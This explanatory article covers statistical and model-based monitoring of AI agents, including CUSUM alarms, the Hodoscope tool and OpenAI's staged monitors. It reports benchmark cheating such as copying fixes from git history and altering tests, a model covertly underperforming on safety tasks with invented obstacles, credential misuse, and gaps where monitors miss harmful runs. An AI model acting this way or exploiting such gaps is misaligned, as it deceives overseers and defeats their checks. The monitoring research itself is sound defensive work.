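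It therefore helps to test the most likely explanations first. A record of what changed shortly before a rise may reduce 200 tests to three or four. Anthropic admits that in 2025 it had no clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes. The list of fields may also omit the relevant condition. The bug in Claude Code affected only sessions that had paused for more than an hour. Few logs would have a field for that, but an analyst could calculate the pauses from the timestamps.

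### The cumulative-sum test

An operator that repeats a test every day has a similar problem. If the tests are independent and use a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (Gomon, Fiocco and colleagues, 2023) advises hospitals against repeatedly comparing death rates over fixed periods for this reason. It recommends a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The test keeps one running score and updates it after every case.

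The operator first chooses the normal failure rate p₀ and a raised rate p₁ that it wants to detect. These determine an allowance k, which lies between the two rates:

k = ln[(1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁)] / ln[p₁ × (1 − p₀) / (p₀ × (1 − p₁))]

With this k, each step of the score is proportional to the evidence that the run provides for the raised rate over the normal one. The operator also chooses an alarm threshold h and then proceeds as follows:

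1. Start with a score of 0.
2. After each run, add 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded, then subtract k.
3. If the score is below 0, set it to 0.
4. If the score has reached h, raise an alarm.

Written as a formula, the update rule is

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + Xₙ − k)

where Xₙ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

*A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM* (Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues) works through a case with a normal failure rate of 1% and a raised rate of 2.5%, for which k is 1/61. Each failure then adds about 0.98 to the score, and each success subtracts about 0.016. If the first run fails, the next 30 succeed and the following one fails, the score goes from 0.98 down to 0.49 and then up to 1.48. This triggers an alarm if the threshold is 1, but the count continues if the threshold is 5.25.

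Step 3 prevents a long good period from offsetting a later decline and hiding it. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) describes this masking in a simpler chart that surgeons use, which adds up the difference between observed and expected complications and never resets.

The threshold determines the trade between false alarms and speed. Saccucci and colleagues calculated the average number of cases until an alarm, starting from a score of 0:

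| True failure rate | Threshold 1 | Threshold 5.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (normal) | 321 | 29,249 |
| 1.5% | 178 | 2,847 |
| 2.5% | 91 | 527 |
| 5% | 41 | 158 |
| 10% | 20 | 66 |

The higher threshold reduces false alarms by a factor of 91 but takes about six times as long to detect the rise to 2.5%. With 10,000 runs a day, the operator would get about 31 false alarms a day at the lower threshold and one every three days at the higher one. At that volume, the higher threshold still detects the rise in just over an hour. Reynolds and Stoumbos showed in 1999 that this kind of CUSUM detects changes substantially faster than grouping cases into batches and testing each batch.

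The second row of the table also shows how much the frequency of false alarms depends on the assumed normal rate. If 1.5% of runs normally fail but the operator has set up the test for 1%, a false alarm occurs every 2,847 runs instead of every 29,249. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) proposes a method that doesn't require knowing the normal rate in advance. It performs about as well as a CUSUM with perfect knowledge if the change comes late, but poorly if the change comes early. An operator that replaces its model every few weeks will often face early changes, because each version has only a short history.

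For the small fault in the earlier example, a CUSUM set to give one false alarm per million runs would detect the rise from 2% to 2.38% after about 14,000 runs on average. Keeping a separate score for each server pool would detect it much sooner. If each pool's score has the same false-alarm rate per run, splitting the runs this way doesn't increase the total number of false alarms, because each run still updates only one score. Each additional field the operator monitors does add false alarms, because each run then updates another score. Updating the scores takes little computing power. Saccucci and colleagues report that the chemical company DuPont has used more than 100,000 CUSUMs a day.

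### When the mix of tasks changes

An agent's overall failure rate can rise even if it succeeds as often as before on every kind of task. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of simple tasks and 6% of hard ones, and 20% of its tasks are hard.

| Situation | Share of hard tasks | Failures on simple tasks | Failures on hard tasks | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20% | 1% | 6% | 2.0% |
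| More hard tasks, no fault | 28% | 1% | 6% | 2.4% |
| Fault, but fewer hard tasks | 9% | 1.5% | 7% | 2.0% |

In the second row, new customers with harder tasks cause the same rise as the server fault. In the third, the agent has become worse at both kinds of task, but the overall rate doesn't show it. Statisticians call this confounding. The mix of tasks changes at the same time as the thing under investigation, and the overall rate can't separate their effects.

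Stratifying here means comparing simple tasks with simple tasks and hard tasks with hard tasks. The operator can then weight the new rates by the old mix of tasks. For the third row, this gives 0.8 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 7% = 2.6%, which reveals the fault. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used stratification to monitor the health of newborn babies. They calculated normal rates from births in 2001 to 2004 and monitored the births of 2005, with separate scores for first-time mothers and for women who had given birth before.

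Grouping by many fields makes the groups too small to score separately. Cordier and colleagues instead estimated each patient's risk in advance from recorded facts such as age, existing illnesses and type of operation, and adjusted every step of the CUSUM to that risk. They applied the method to 10,974 operations by 45 surgeons and estimated the risks from a separate set of operations.

On the log-likelihood scale, a score set to detect a doubling of the agent's odds of failure would fall by 0.010 after a success on a simple task and by 0.058 after a success on a hard one. A failure would raise it by 0.68 on a simple task and by 0.63 on a hard one. If more hard tasks arrive, the additional failures raise the score, but the larger deductions for successes offset this.

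Runs can be stratified only by recorded fields, and the field should be one that the fault couldn't have changed, such as the user's request. If a fault makes the agent retry more often, comparing only runs with the same number of retries hides part of the damage. A fault may also change the mix of users by driving away the people it affects. If the Claude Code users who cancelled had the hardest tasks, their departure would have lowered the overall failure rate.

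Comparing server pools during the same hour rules out changes over time as the cause of a difference, but the pools may still receive different work. Servers meant for very long inputs would normally handle longer and perhaps harder tasks, so an analyst looking for the first fault of 2025 can compare short requests on those servers with short requests elsewhere. A more thorough solution is to release a new version gradually to randomly chosen users, because the users with and without it will then have similar tasks on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. Anthropic plans gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude Code less intelligent, but it doesn't say how it will choose the users.

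Sending the same test prompts repeatedly also keeps the mix constant. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) does this and applies a statistical test that allows continuous checking. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, but had no list of confirmed changes to check them against.

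Fixed test prompts detect a change that affects every request much more easily than one confined to a few servers. In August 2025, 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers. A test prompt sent every hour would have reached those servers about once every five days, if it had the same chance of going there as any other request.

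## Hodoscope: finding behaviours nobody has named

Testing for a change in a failure rate requires someone to define failure beforehand. Rules and language-model monitors depend on the same decision and can miss misconduct that their designers did not anticipate. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which coding agents repair known faults in real software. One agent ran "git log", which lists a project's past changes, and found the official repair, which it could copy. When the researchers showed this action to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether it was suspicious, the model called it "a routine investigation step". After they described the exploit, the model identified the problem immediately.

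This is a single case, and the model judged one action rather than the whole run. It was also partly right, since programmers do use this command routinely. But test designers have the same difficulty. Kirgis and colleagues point out that agents have already altered evaluation code and exploited scoring bugs in ways the designers did not foresee, so better tests can't rule out every exploit in advance.

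Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan built Hodoscope, a tool that helps people find misconduct without first having to describe it. It compares groups of runs, such as those of different models, and shows a person what one group does much more often than the others. The person then decides whether the behaviour is bad. *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* (2026) explains that they left this decision to people because model monitors often accepted an agent's sophisticated justification for cheating. The method only works if misconduct is more common in some groups than in others.

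### From actions to a map

Suppose the operator of the purchasing agent compares a new model version with two older ones. In some runs, the new version writes the false "approved by manager" notes from the earlier example, which nobody has thought to look for.

Hodoscope splits each run into individual actions. A language model (GPT-5.2 in the main experiments) reads each action with its result and writes two lines of about ten words each, one on what the agent did and one on the probable reason. For the false notes, these could be "Added an approval statement to an order" and "To get the order accepted". The model has to leave out file and project names, because otherwise actions would group by project instead of by behaviour. Zhong and colleagues tuned the model's instructions on 19 ordinary programming actions, none of which involved cheating.

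An embedding model then turns each summary into a vector, here a list of 3,072 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar vectors. The t-SNE method plots the actions on a two-dimensional map so that people can view them, and it keeps similar actions close together. Distances between far-apart regions of the map mean little.

The next step measures how densely each group occupies each part of the map. Kernel density estimation places a small smooth hill over every action and adds the hills up, scaled so that each group's total is 1. A group with more runs therefore doesn't look denser just because it is larger. For any point on the map, the software calculates

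difference for a group = its density − average density of the other groups

If the region with the approval notes has a density of 0.10 for the new version, and 0.01 and 0.03 for the older ones, the difference is 0.10 minus the older versions' average of 0.02, or 0.08. The map colours such regions red, and a reviewer can click on any point to read the original action.

Reviewers can also follow a suggested reading order, which begins with the action that has the largest difference. Each remaining action then gets a score:

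score = weight × distance to the nearest action already chosen

The weight lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the difference. An action with weight 1 at a distance of 0.2 scores 0.2, while one with weight 0.5 at a distance of 1.5 scores 0.75 and ranks higher. If the ranking ignored distance, the reviewer might read 20 examples of the same behaviour in a row.

### Discoveries in three coding tests

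Zhong and colleagues applied the tool to more than 63,000 actions from three coding tests. They report that each discovery took less than ten minutes and that they never had to read more than 12 actions.

Only one discovery was new. In Commit0, a test where an agent must rewrite a software project after most of its code has been removed, MiniMax-M2.5 stood out on a map of 15 models for searching the project's history. The history still contained the original code, and the agent was copying it. After Zhong and colleagues reported this, the maintainers removed the history and tested the models again. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each.

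The retest is much better evidence of cheating than the cluster alone, at least for MiniMax-M2.5. The other four results are less certain. All the published scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests a test of 16 tasks. If so, a loss of 12.5 points is two tasks, and an agent's score could vary that much between two runs of the same test.

The change in running time suggests that a simpler check might have exposed the same fault. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut. Zhong and colleagues did not compare their tool with such checks.

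The other two discoveries were already known. ImpossibleBench gives agents tasks that they can pass only by cheating. The researchers compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original, solvable versions. Separate clusters appeared for changing the tests, adding code that handles only the tested case, and keeping hidden variables to satisfy the tests. Zhong and Raghunathan had helped to create ImpossibleBench, so they already knew what cheating on it looks like. Another reviewer might have needed longer to recognise it. The third discovery was the git-log exploit on SWE-bench. The exploit's commands made up 79 of iQuest-Coder-V1's 4,006 actions (2.0%) and formed a visible cluster when the researchers compared the model with four others.

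### How much reading it saves

To measure the reviewer's effort, Zhong and colleagues wrote strict rules that identify clear cases of misconduct, such as changing a test file. They then counted how many actions a reviewer would read, in the suggested order, before reaching the first such case. They repeated this ten times per test, using a random half of the actions each time.

| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
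|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With older, cheaper models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Standard clustering method (HDBSCAN) | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Share of actions that were clear misconduct | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |

The tool reduced the effort by factors of about 6, 23 and 10 compared with random reading. It also did better than HDBSCAN, even though the researchers had used the correct answers to tune HDBSCAN's settings. They explain that HDBSCAN picks out any action unlike those of the other groups, whether it is a one-off or part of a concentrated pattern.

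Comparing groups, the tool's central idea, mattered much less in two of the three tests. On Commit0 and SWE-bench, starting with the densest parts of the suspect group's own map was almost as effective. On ImpossibleBench, the comparison reduced the average from 62 actions to 4, though the average without it varied widely between repetitions.

The figures also leave out some of the work. The count begins after the reviewer has chosen the right group, but a reviewer facing 15 models doesn't know which one to examine. It also holds only if the reviewer recognises misconduct on sight. On ImpossibleBench and SWE-bench, the first 20 suggested actions contained on average only one or two clear cases, though the strict rules may have missed some others.

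Summarising 11,855 actions from the SWE-bench comparison and turning the summaries into vectors cost about $35, or 0.3 cents per action. At that rate, a million purchasing runs a day with five actions each would cost about $15,000 a day. The operator could reduce this considerably by using the cheaper models, and could also analyse only a sample of its runs.

### Turning discoveries into instructions for monitors

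Once a person has named a behaviour, the operator can describe it to an ordinary monitor. Zhong and colleagues tested this on ImpossibleBench. In less than ten minutes, they picked six examples of cheating from the clusters. They then added these, with short comments, to the instructions of four language-model monitors.

They measured the effect with AUC (called AUROC earlier), which shows how reliably a monitor ranks cheating runs above honest ones. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They also measured the share of cheating runs each monitor caught when its threshold wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs.

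| Monitor | AUC before | AUC after | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The monitor that improved most, by 6.5 points of AUC, still caught nothing at the 5% threshold. GPT-4.1's improvement was useful to an operator, but even with the examples it ranked runs far less well than GPT-5.4-nano did without them. The strongest monitor became much worse with the examples. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have made it focus on particular tricks at the expense of its broader reasoning. They did not test other examples or vary the number of examples.

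The experiment also doesn't test the original problem very directly. The standard instructions already told every monitor to look for cheating and never to accept changes to the tests, so some of the examples illustrated a rule the monitors already had. The git-log case is closer to a real unknown, because recognising the exploit depended on having the description. An operator should therefore test new instructions on labelled runs before adopting them, especially if its monitor is already good.

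### Clio and Anthropic Insights

Anthropic's Clio, from December 2024, also looks for patterns that nobody has specified, but it groups whole conversations and has to keep their contents private. A model extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as its topic or language, and is told to leave out private details. Clio groups conversations with similar topics, and a model gives each group a title and a short description. Analysts can browse the groups, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones.

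Three further measures protect privacy. The software discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, the model that describes the clusters has to omit private information, and another model removes any description that still contains some. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Anthropic found no private data in the final clusters. *Clio* also reports 94% accuracy in recovering the known topics of 19,476 artificial conversations. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

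Requiring a minimum number of accounts per cluster also hides misuse by one person or a small group. For safety work, Anthropic therefore switches off the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can link clusters to accounts. It used Clio in this way in October 2024, when it released a model that could operate a computer. Staff examined clusters of computer-use sessions for risks that their tests had not anticipated, refined the safety measures and took action against some accounts.

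Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to some outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The groups wrote the questions Claude answered about each conversation, but saw only the categories and their sizes. METR's sample came from Claude Code and covered the weeks before and after a model release, so it could compare versions, as a Hodoscope user would.

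A team at Imperial College London audited the pilot's privacy and identified no users. Outside researchers still dispute how strong the protection is. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private details from artificial conversations in a local copy of Clio. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical against the real system.

### OpenAI's example with synthetic orders

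In 2026, OpenAI published a cookbook (a worked programming example) that shows how to look for patterns in the records of a team of agents. The agents process orders for electric cars, with specialists handling pricing, supply, factory capacity and legal rules. Each order leaves a trace of the agents' messages, tool calls and handovers.

The example starts with separate checks on each run, such as whether the right specialist took part and whether a person reviewed a risky order. The software then condenses each trace into a short document, groups the documents into recurring patterns, and breaks the patterns down by facts such as order type. Finally, an engineer examines one important pattern to find the agent or handover that probably caused it. OpenAI calls this a "macro eval".

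The example shows how to combine verdicts on single runs with the evidence needed to explain them. A late handover may look like a small mistake in one order, but an engineer who finds it in many orders with a substitute supplier knows where to look for the cause. The software counts runs that ended before their traces were saved but excludes them from the analysis. An operator should examine those runs separately, because they may include the worst failures.

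The example can't show how well the method finds unexpected failures, because its orders and traces are synthetic. Its designers chose the types of order and the events that disrupt them, so a cluster that matches one of these types only confirms that the software can recover what they put in. The verdicts on individual runs also come from checks written in advance, so a fault outside those checks gets no verdict. OpenAI says the goal is to reduce thousands of events to a few understandable patterns, not to classify them perfectly.

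### When the map shows nothing

Comparing groups cannot reveal a behaviour that is equally common in all of them. Suppose one of 15 models has a density of 0.10 in some region and the others have none there. The difference between that model and the average of the other 14 is then 0.10. If four of the others also have 0.10, that average rises to 0.029 and the difference falls to 0.071. If all 15 have 0.10, the difference is zero.

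Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this limit but reply that reviewers can still start with the densest regions, which was faster than random reading in all three tests. They also expect newer models to cheat in ways that older ones don't. An operator with good contextual fields can also try other groupings. For example, if every model version writes false approvals, but only for orders above the limit, comparing large and small orders will reveal the behaviour. It will also highlight many harmless differences, because large orders need different work.

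Rare events are harder to find because a few actions don't form a visible cluster. Zhong and colleagues say that finding them would probably need further assumptions or a monitor aimed at them. Recording more runs helps little, since density measures a group's share of actions in a region, and that share stays the same. The rarest misconduct in their tests made up 1.1% of the group's actions. If it were one action in a million, someone reading actions in random order would need to read about a million to find the first case, and even a 23-fold reduction would leave about 43,000.

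Such numbers can be very small. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of conversations included requests that broke the company's election rules. A sample of 250,000 would contain about five such conversations, too few to estimate the rate closely.

Summaries can also hide the detail that reveals a fraud. Hodoscope's instructions remove specific names so that similar actions from different projects are grouped together. For the purchasing agent, every order might become "Placed an order with a supplier", whether the payment goes to an honest firm or to a bank account that twelve sham suppliers share. The researchers answer that the display still includes the original action, and that without summaries the reviewer had to examine 31 actions instead of 3 on SWE-bench. Both points are true, but the reviewer will open the original only if something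 on the map has attracted attention. Counting account numbers in the decision records is a better way to find fraud that depends on one repeated value.

The language model that writes the summaries also guesses why the agent acted. If an agent gives a false but plausible reason, the model may repeat it in the summary and place the action among harmless ones. A person makes the final judgement, but the model influences which actions that person sees.

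Reviewers have to know the rules of the task to interpret even a clear cluster. For example, searching a project's history is cheating on Commit0 but ordinary work almost everywhere else. Zhong and colleagues treat this reliance on the reviewer as an advantage, because the tool doesn't impose one definition of misconduct on every use.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that cluster descriptions can also mislead the reviewer. If asked to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. The instructions for describing clusters also favour clear statements of harm, so ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic withdrew all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that faulty wording had produced misleading clusters. Such errors are hard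 to notice when privacy rules prevent analysts from reading the conversations.

Cluster sizes are unreliable as well. Two analyses of the same data produce different clusters. Each conversation can belong to only one cluster, but about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. If a cluster of false approvals contains 60 runs in March and 90 in April, the increase may therefore come from the grouping. Anthropic recommends using a question with fixed answers to measure how common something is, and reading the clusters to learn what kinds of cases it includes. The operator would ask of every run whether the agent claimed an approval, allow "yes", "no" and "unclear" as answers, and check the claims against the approval log.

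## OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents: screening, sampling and review

To ask one question of every run, a language model has to read every run, which takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI monitors many of its own agents this way. In March 2026, a single model read finished coding sessions. By October, OpenAI had a series of checks in which methods that use little computing power select the runs that more computationally demanding methods examine.

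### One model reading finished sessions

OpenAI's staff use its coding agents for their own work. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes how a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed nearly all of the agents' sessions after they ended, including the tool calls and reasoning. When an agent's behaviour seemed to go against the user's intent or the company's security rules, the model sent the case to a person.

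In five months and tens of millions of runs, the monitor raised no alerts at the highest severity. The roughly 1,000 moderate alerts averaged about seven a day, few enough for a small team to read properly. Many came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, so ordinary work produced even fewer.

The high coverage also applied only to coding sessions. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the July attack on the software platform Hugging Face began during internal cybersecurity tests, where OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour (conduct that departs from what the developer intends, such as deception or unauthorised action). A company that measures coverage for only one kind of work can report almost 100% while its other agents run unmonitored, so the calculation should include every run of every agent.

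### Four stages, from cheap to expensive

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes the expanded system. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the system covers all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and every evaluation and reinforcement learning run with models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward. The system also covers most work by models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, monitoring extended to all internal deployments that use tools.

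Activation probes are the monitoring stage that needs the least computation. Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text, and a probe is a small classifier that looks for worrying patterns in them. Probes add little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that OpenAI sets the probes to catch as many risks as possible, even if this causes false alarms. Training runs of the most capable models and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the next stage.

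In OpenAI's monitoring, a language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. Diario TI adds that this model gets the same context the agent had when it acted. The model can therefore assess whether an action made sense at the time, but it may not see an instruction from hours earlier that has dropped out of the agent's context.

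If the reviewing model flags something, an investigating agent follows up. It can read the monitored agent's whole history, look up the purpose of an evaluation, and write and run code in an isolated environment to examine evidence. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for cases that may need immediate action, such as an agent that has left its isolated environment. The alignment investigator collects behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger.

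For evaluations, reinforcement learning and internal Codex use, another automatic stage compares the transcript with outside evidence, such as network logs, system measurements and reports of past incidents. For example, a transcript may show a download from an internal server while the network log shows a connection to an outside address. The security investigator uses this evidence to decide whether to alert a person. At this stage, OpenAI also compares alignment reports from different cases to find recurring patterns that cannot be seen in a single run.

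OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the process being monitored. Probes can reduce that share by selecting which runs a language model reads. Suppose the whole 20% comes from having the model read every run, and probes flag 10% of runs. If the model reads only the flagged runs and a random 5% of the rest, it reads 14.5% of all runs, and the share falls to about 3%.

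### What a second monitor adds

In the million-run example, the monitor flags nine of the day's ten harmful runs and about 1,000 harmless ones. Suppose that a second monitor, with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, examines only these:

harmful runs left: 9 × 0.9 = 8.1

harmless runs left: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10

Precision rises from 0.9% to 45%. If a person needs half an hour to review each flagged run, daily review time falls from about 500 hours to nine. But the operator misses about two harmful runs a day instead of one.

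This improvement is surprisingly large for a monitor with ten times the false-positive rate of the one before it. It depends on the monitors' errors being independent, meaning that when one monitor flags a harmless run, the other is no more likely to flag it too. In practice, monitors often make mistakes on the same runs. The table shows what happens if the second monitor repeats a larger share of the first's false alarms.

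| Share of false alarms that the second monitor repeats | Harmful runs left | Harmless runs left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| 10% | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| 30% | 8.1 | 300 | 2.6% |
| 100% | 8.1 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

Every row is compatible with the second monitor having a false-positive rate of 1% over all harmless runs. At that rate, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, which could include all 1,000 of the first monitor's. The operator therefore can't find out which row applies by testing the second monitor on ordinary runs, and has to test it on harmless runs that the first monitor flagged.

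Stages that use different evidence are more likely to make independent errors. Probes use activations, the reviewing model uses text, and the last automatic stage adds network records. More context also helps, because an agent that attacks a server looks dangerous to any monitor that sees only the attack, but an investigator can find out that the attack was assigned in a cybersecurity test.

Several stages, however, rely on the same written reasoning as evidence. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than its predecessor in some tests. If misleading reasoning makes a harmful run look innocent to the reviewing model, it may also mislead the investigating agent.

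Shared misses affect the result differently from shared false alarms. If both monitors would miss the same harmful run, the second causes no additional loss, because the first never passes that run on. In the example, all nine remaining harmful runs could then stay flagged after the second check. But shared misses make it much harder to discover what the first monitor overlooks.

### What the random 5% is for

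To check for activity the probes missed, OpenAI sends the reviewing model a random 5% of what they let pass. According to Diario TI, OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment.

In the million-run example, about 999,000 runs pass the first monitor, and one of them is harmful. A 5% sample contains about 50,000 runs and has a 5% chance of including the harmful one. Each sampled run represents 20 runs that passed, so the estimate is

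missed harmful runs = harmful runs found in the sample / 0.05

Over 20 days, the sample will contain one missed run on average. If it contains exactly one, the operator estimates that the monitor missed 20 harmful runs in that time. The monitor caught about 180, so its estimated true-positive rate is 180 out of 200, or 90%. But one case is very little evidence. The true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to about 110, and with 110 misses the true-positive rate would be only 62%.

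On most days, the sample will contain no harmful runs. The 3/N rule given earlier for false alarms then applies to misses too. If a share q of the passed runs is harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of 50,000 is (1 − q)^50,000, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/50,000. The operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 6 in 100,000 passed runs were harmful.

At a rate of 6 in 100,000, the monitor would miss 60 harmful runs in a day of a million runs. If it caught nine others, its true-positive rate would be 13%. One daily sample with no harmful runs therefore can't distinguish a good monitor from a very bad one. After 20 such days, the limit falls to three in a million, or about three missed runs a day, and the true-positive rate is then at least about 75%. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that rare failures may take long observation to detect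 and that changing users and tasks complicate comparisons between models. If the operator replaces the model on day ten, it can't simply treat the 20 days as one sample.

The sample also adds review work. A reviewing model with a 1% false-positive rate will wrongly flag about 500 of the 50,000 runs sampled each day, compared with ten of the runs that the first monitor flagged. People can't read 500 more runs a day to find one harmful run every 20 days, so an investigating agent has to clear most of these flags.

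The log should therefore record whether each reviewed run was flagged or randomly sampled, along with the sampling rate. An analyst needs this information to combine the two groups into one estimate, multiplying the sampled cases by 20 and counting the flagged ones once.

OpenAI's 5% sample measures what the probes miss, but shows little about what the reviewing model misses. To estimate that, an operator would also need to sample runs that the reviewing model classified as harmless and have an investigator or a person review them. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among its methods of testing the monitors.

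### When the reviewer doesn't recognise the case

The limit of 6 in 100,000 holds only if the reviewer recognises every harmful run they read. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, the effective sample size halves and the limit doubles to 12 in 100,000. If the reviewer recognises none, finding no harmful runs in the sample provides no evidence about how common they are.

*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of one such case. Researchers noticed that Astra abandoned working solutions on safety tasks, added unnecessary preconditions, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and the monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment. A larger random sample wouldn't have helped if the same monitors had reviewed it.

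OpenAI did find a difference when it compared groups of runs. It gave Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. Marcus Williams of OpenAI says the company has no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model treats the safety tasks as questionable but does not openly refuse them.

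An operator can measure how well a monitor recognises cases by testing it on ones with known answers. According to Diario TI, OpenAI does this with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. Monitors using GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those using its sister models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI concedes that part of this advantage came from instructions it had tuned for Sol, and it gives no detection rates. Diario TI also reports that METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, found gaps in coverage when they tested the version before the expansion.

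OpenAI uses "auditor agents" to find failures too rare to appear in ordinary traffic. These agents change tasks and environments until the model under test misbehaves. *How we measure alignment* reports that the auditors have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacements for lost records. OpenAI can then check whether its monitors would catch these cases. Because the auditors deliberately search for failures, their results don't show how common those failures are in ordinary use.

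### Sampling 0.2% of runs

Reading only a sample of runs takes much less work than reading them all. Anthropic has done this for part of its internal traffic, with a sampling rate of 0.2% for some of it, according to its August 2026 *Risk Report*. At that rate, a million runs a day would give a sample of 2,000, and a fault that affects 2% of runs would appear in about 40 of the sampled runs.

A single incident is much easier to miss. Suppose that seven runs belong to one incident and that the operator samples every run independently at a rate s. The chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

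1 − (1 − s)^7

which is about 1.4% at a rate of 0.2%. The next table shows how this changes with the sampling rate.

| Share of runs sampled | Chance of sampling at least one of seven related runs | Related runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.4% | about 1,500 |
| 1% | 6.8% | 299 |
| 5% | 30% | 59 |
| 50% | 99% | 5 |

A reviewer may need to see at least two of the seven runs to recognise that they belong together. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the chance of sampling two or more of them is about 1 in 12,000. The operator can improve on this by retrieving all related runs whenever one sampled run looks suspicious. The chance of finding the whole incident is then 1.4%, provided that the log has the account or parent-run identifiers needed to retrieve the other runs.

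OpenAI uses its 5% sample differently, to supplement probes that examine all of the traffic the sample is drawn from. If a probe has even a 50% chance of catching each of the seven runs, and these chances are independent, it will catch at least one of them 99% of the time. Sampling is a poor substitute for a monitor for catching rare incidents and is better used to measure how well the monitor works.

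### From a flag to a person

For Codex traffic and the most advanced training runs, the reviewing model checks an agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to free space in its context. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes. If checks ran exactly every 30 minutes, an event at a random moment would be checked 15 minutes later on average, however long the turn lasted.

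High-priority security alerts then usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, but only where OpenAI has enabled paging, which alerts the person on duty directly. According to Diario TI, OpenAI pages staff at any hour only for its most advanced training. Paging is limited to working hours for other traffic and is off for internal Codex traffic.

OpenAI's reason is the number of false alarms. In the million-run example, even the two-stage system produces ten a day. If they arrive evenly around the clock, six or seven come between 5 p.m. and 9 a.m., which is more often than most people would accept being woken.

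If staff review alerts only from nine to five on weekdays, an alert that arrives at a random time waits about 15 hours on average, and one from Friday evening can wait more than 60. Automatically pausing the affected work can limit the damage in the meantime. Some critical alerts already trigger a pause, and OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would pause the work if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

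An automatic pause disrupts work unnecessarily when the alarm is false. Pausing the purchasing agent for an hour delays a few chairs, while a paused large training run leaves many expensive machines idle. The operator can set a lower threshold for pausing where a pause is less disruptive.

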